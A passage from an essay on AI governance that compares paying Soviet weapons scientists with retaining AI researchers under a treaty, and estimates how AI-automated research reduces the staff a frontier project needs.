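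Monitoring was incomplete even with Russia's cooperation. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2001 that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked. Russia had given the department no access to scientists at critical defence ministry institutes. Russia later withdrew from the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

The comparison with AI is weak, mainly because of money. The Soviet scientists' employer had stopped paying them properly, and few private companies wanted bomb designers, so a modest grant could change what a scientist decided to do. By 2001, Congress had provided $227 million for the two centres over seven years. Meta reportedly offered individual AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025, so two or three such offers would cost as much. AI researchers also work for many companies in many countries, and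 their ordinary commercial work uses the same skills as the work a treaty would ban.

The precedent would fit better after a treaty had shut down the leading laboratories. Thousands of researchers would then need new jobs, and paying them to work on safety or verification might keep some of them out of secret projects.

### When AI does the research

All these measures assume that a project needs many skilled people, which is becoming less true. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent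 in February.

Anthropic produced all of these figures about its own product. The first two carry some legal weight because they come from a securities filing, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. The 26 per cent figure is more relevant here, but the evidence for it is weaker because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

If the figure is roughly right and supervision takes little time, people still do about 74 per cent of the work. A project the size of DeepSeek-V3, which had 199 authors, would then need about 147 people. At 90 per cent automation it would need 20. A government could find 20 loyal engineers more easily than 199, and a rival that lured away a few dozen junior researchers would hardly slow the project. Losing one of the 20 would hurt more, which may be why China is reportedly concentrating on founders and top researchers.

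A country short of engineers could replace some of them with open-weight models. Those models also need chips, so automated research would compete with training runs and paying customers for the same hardware.
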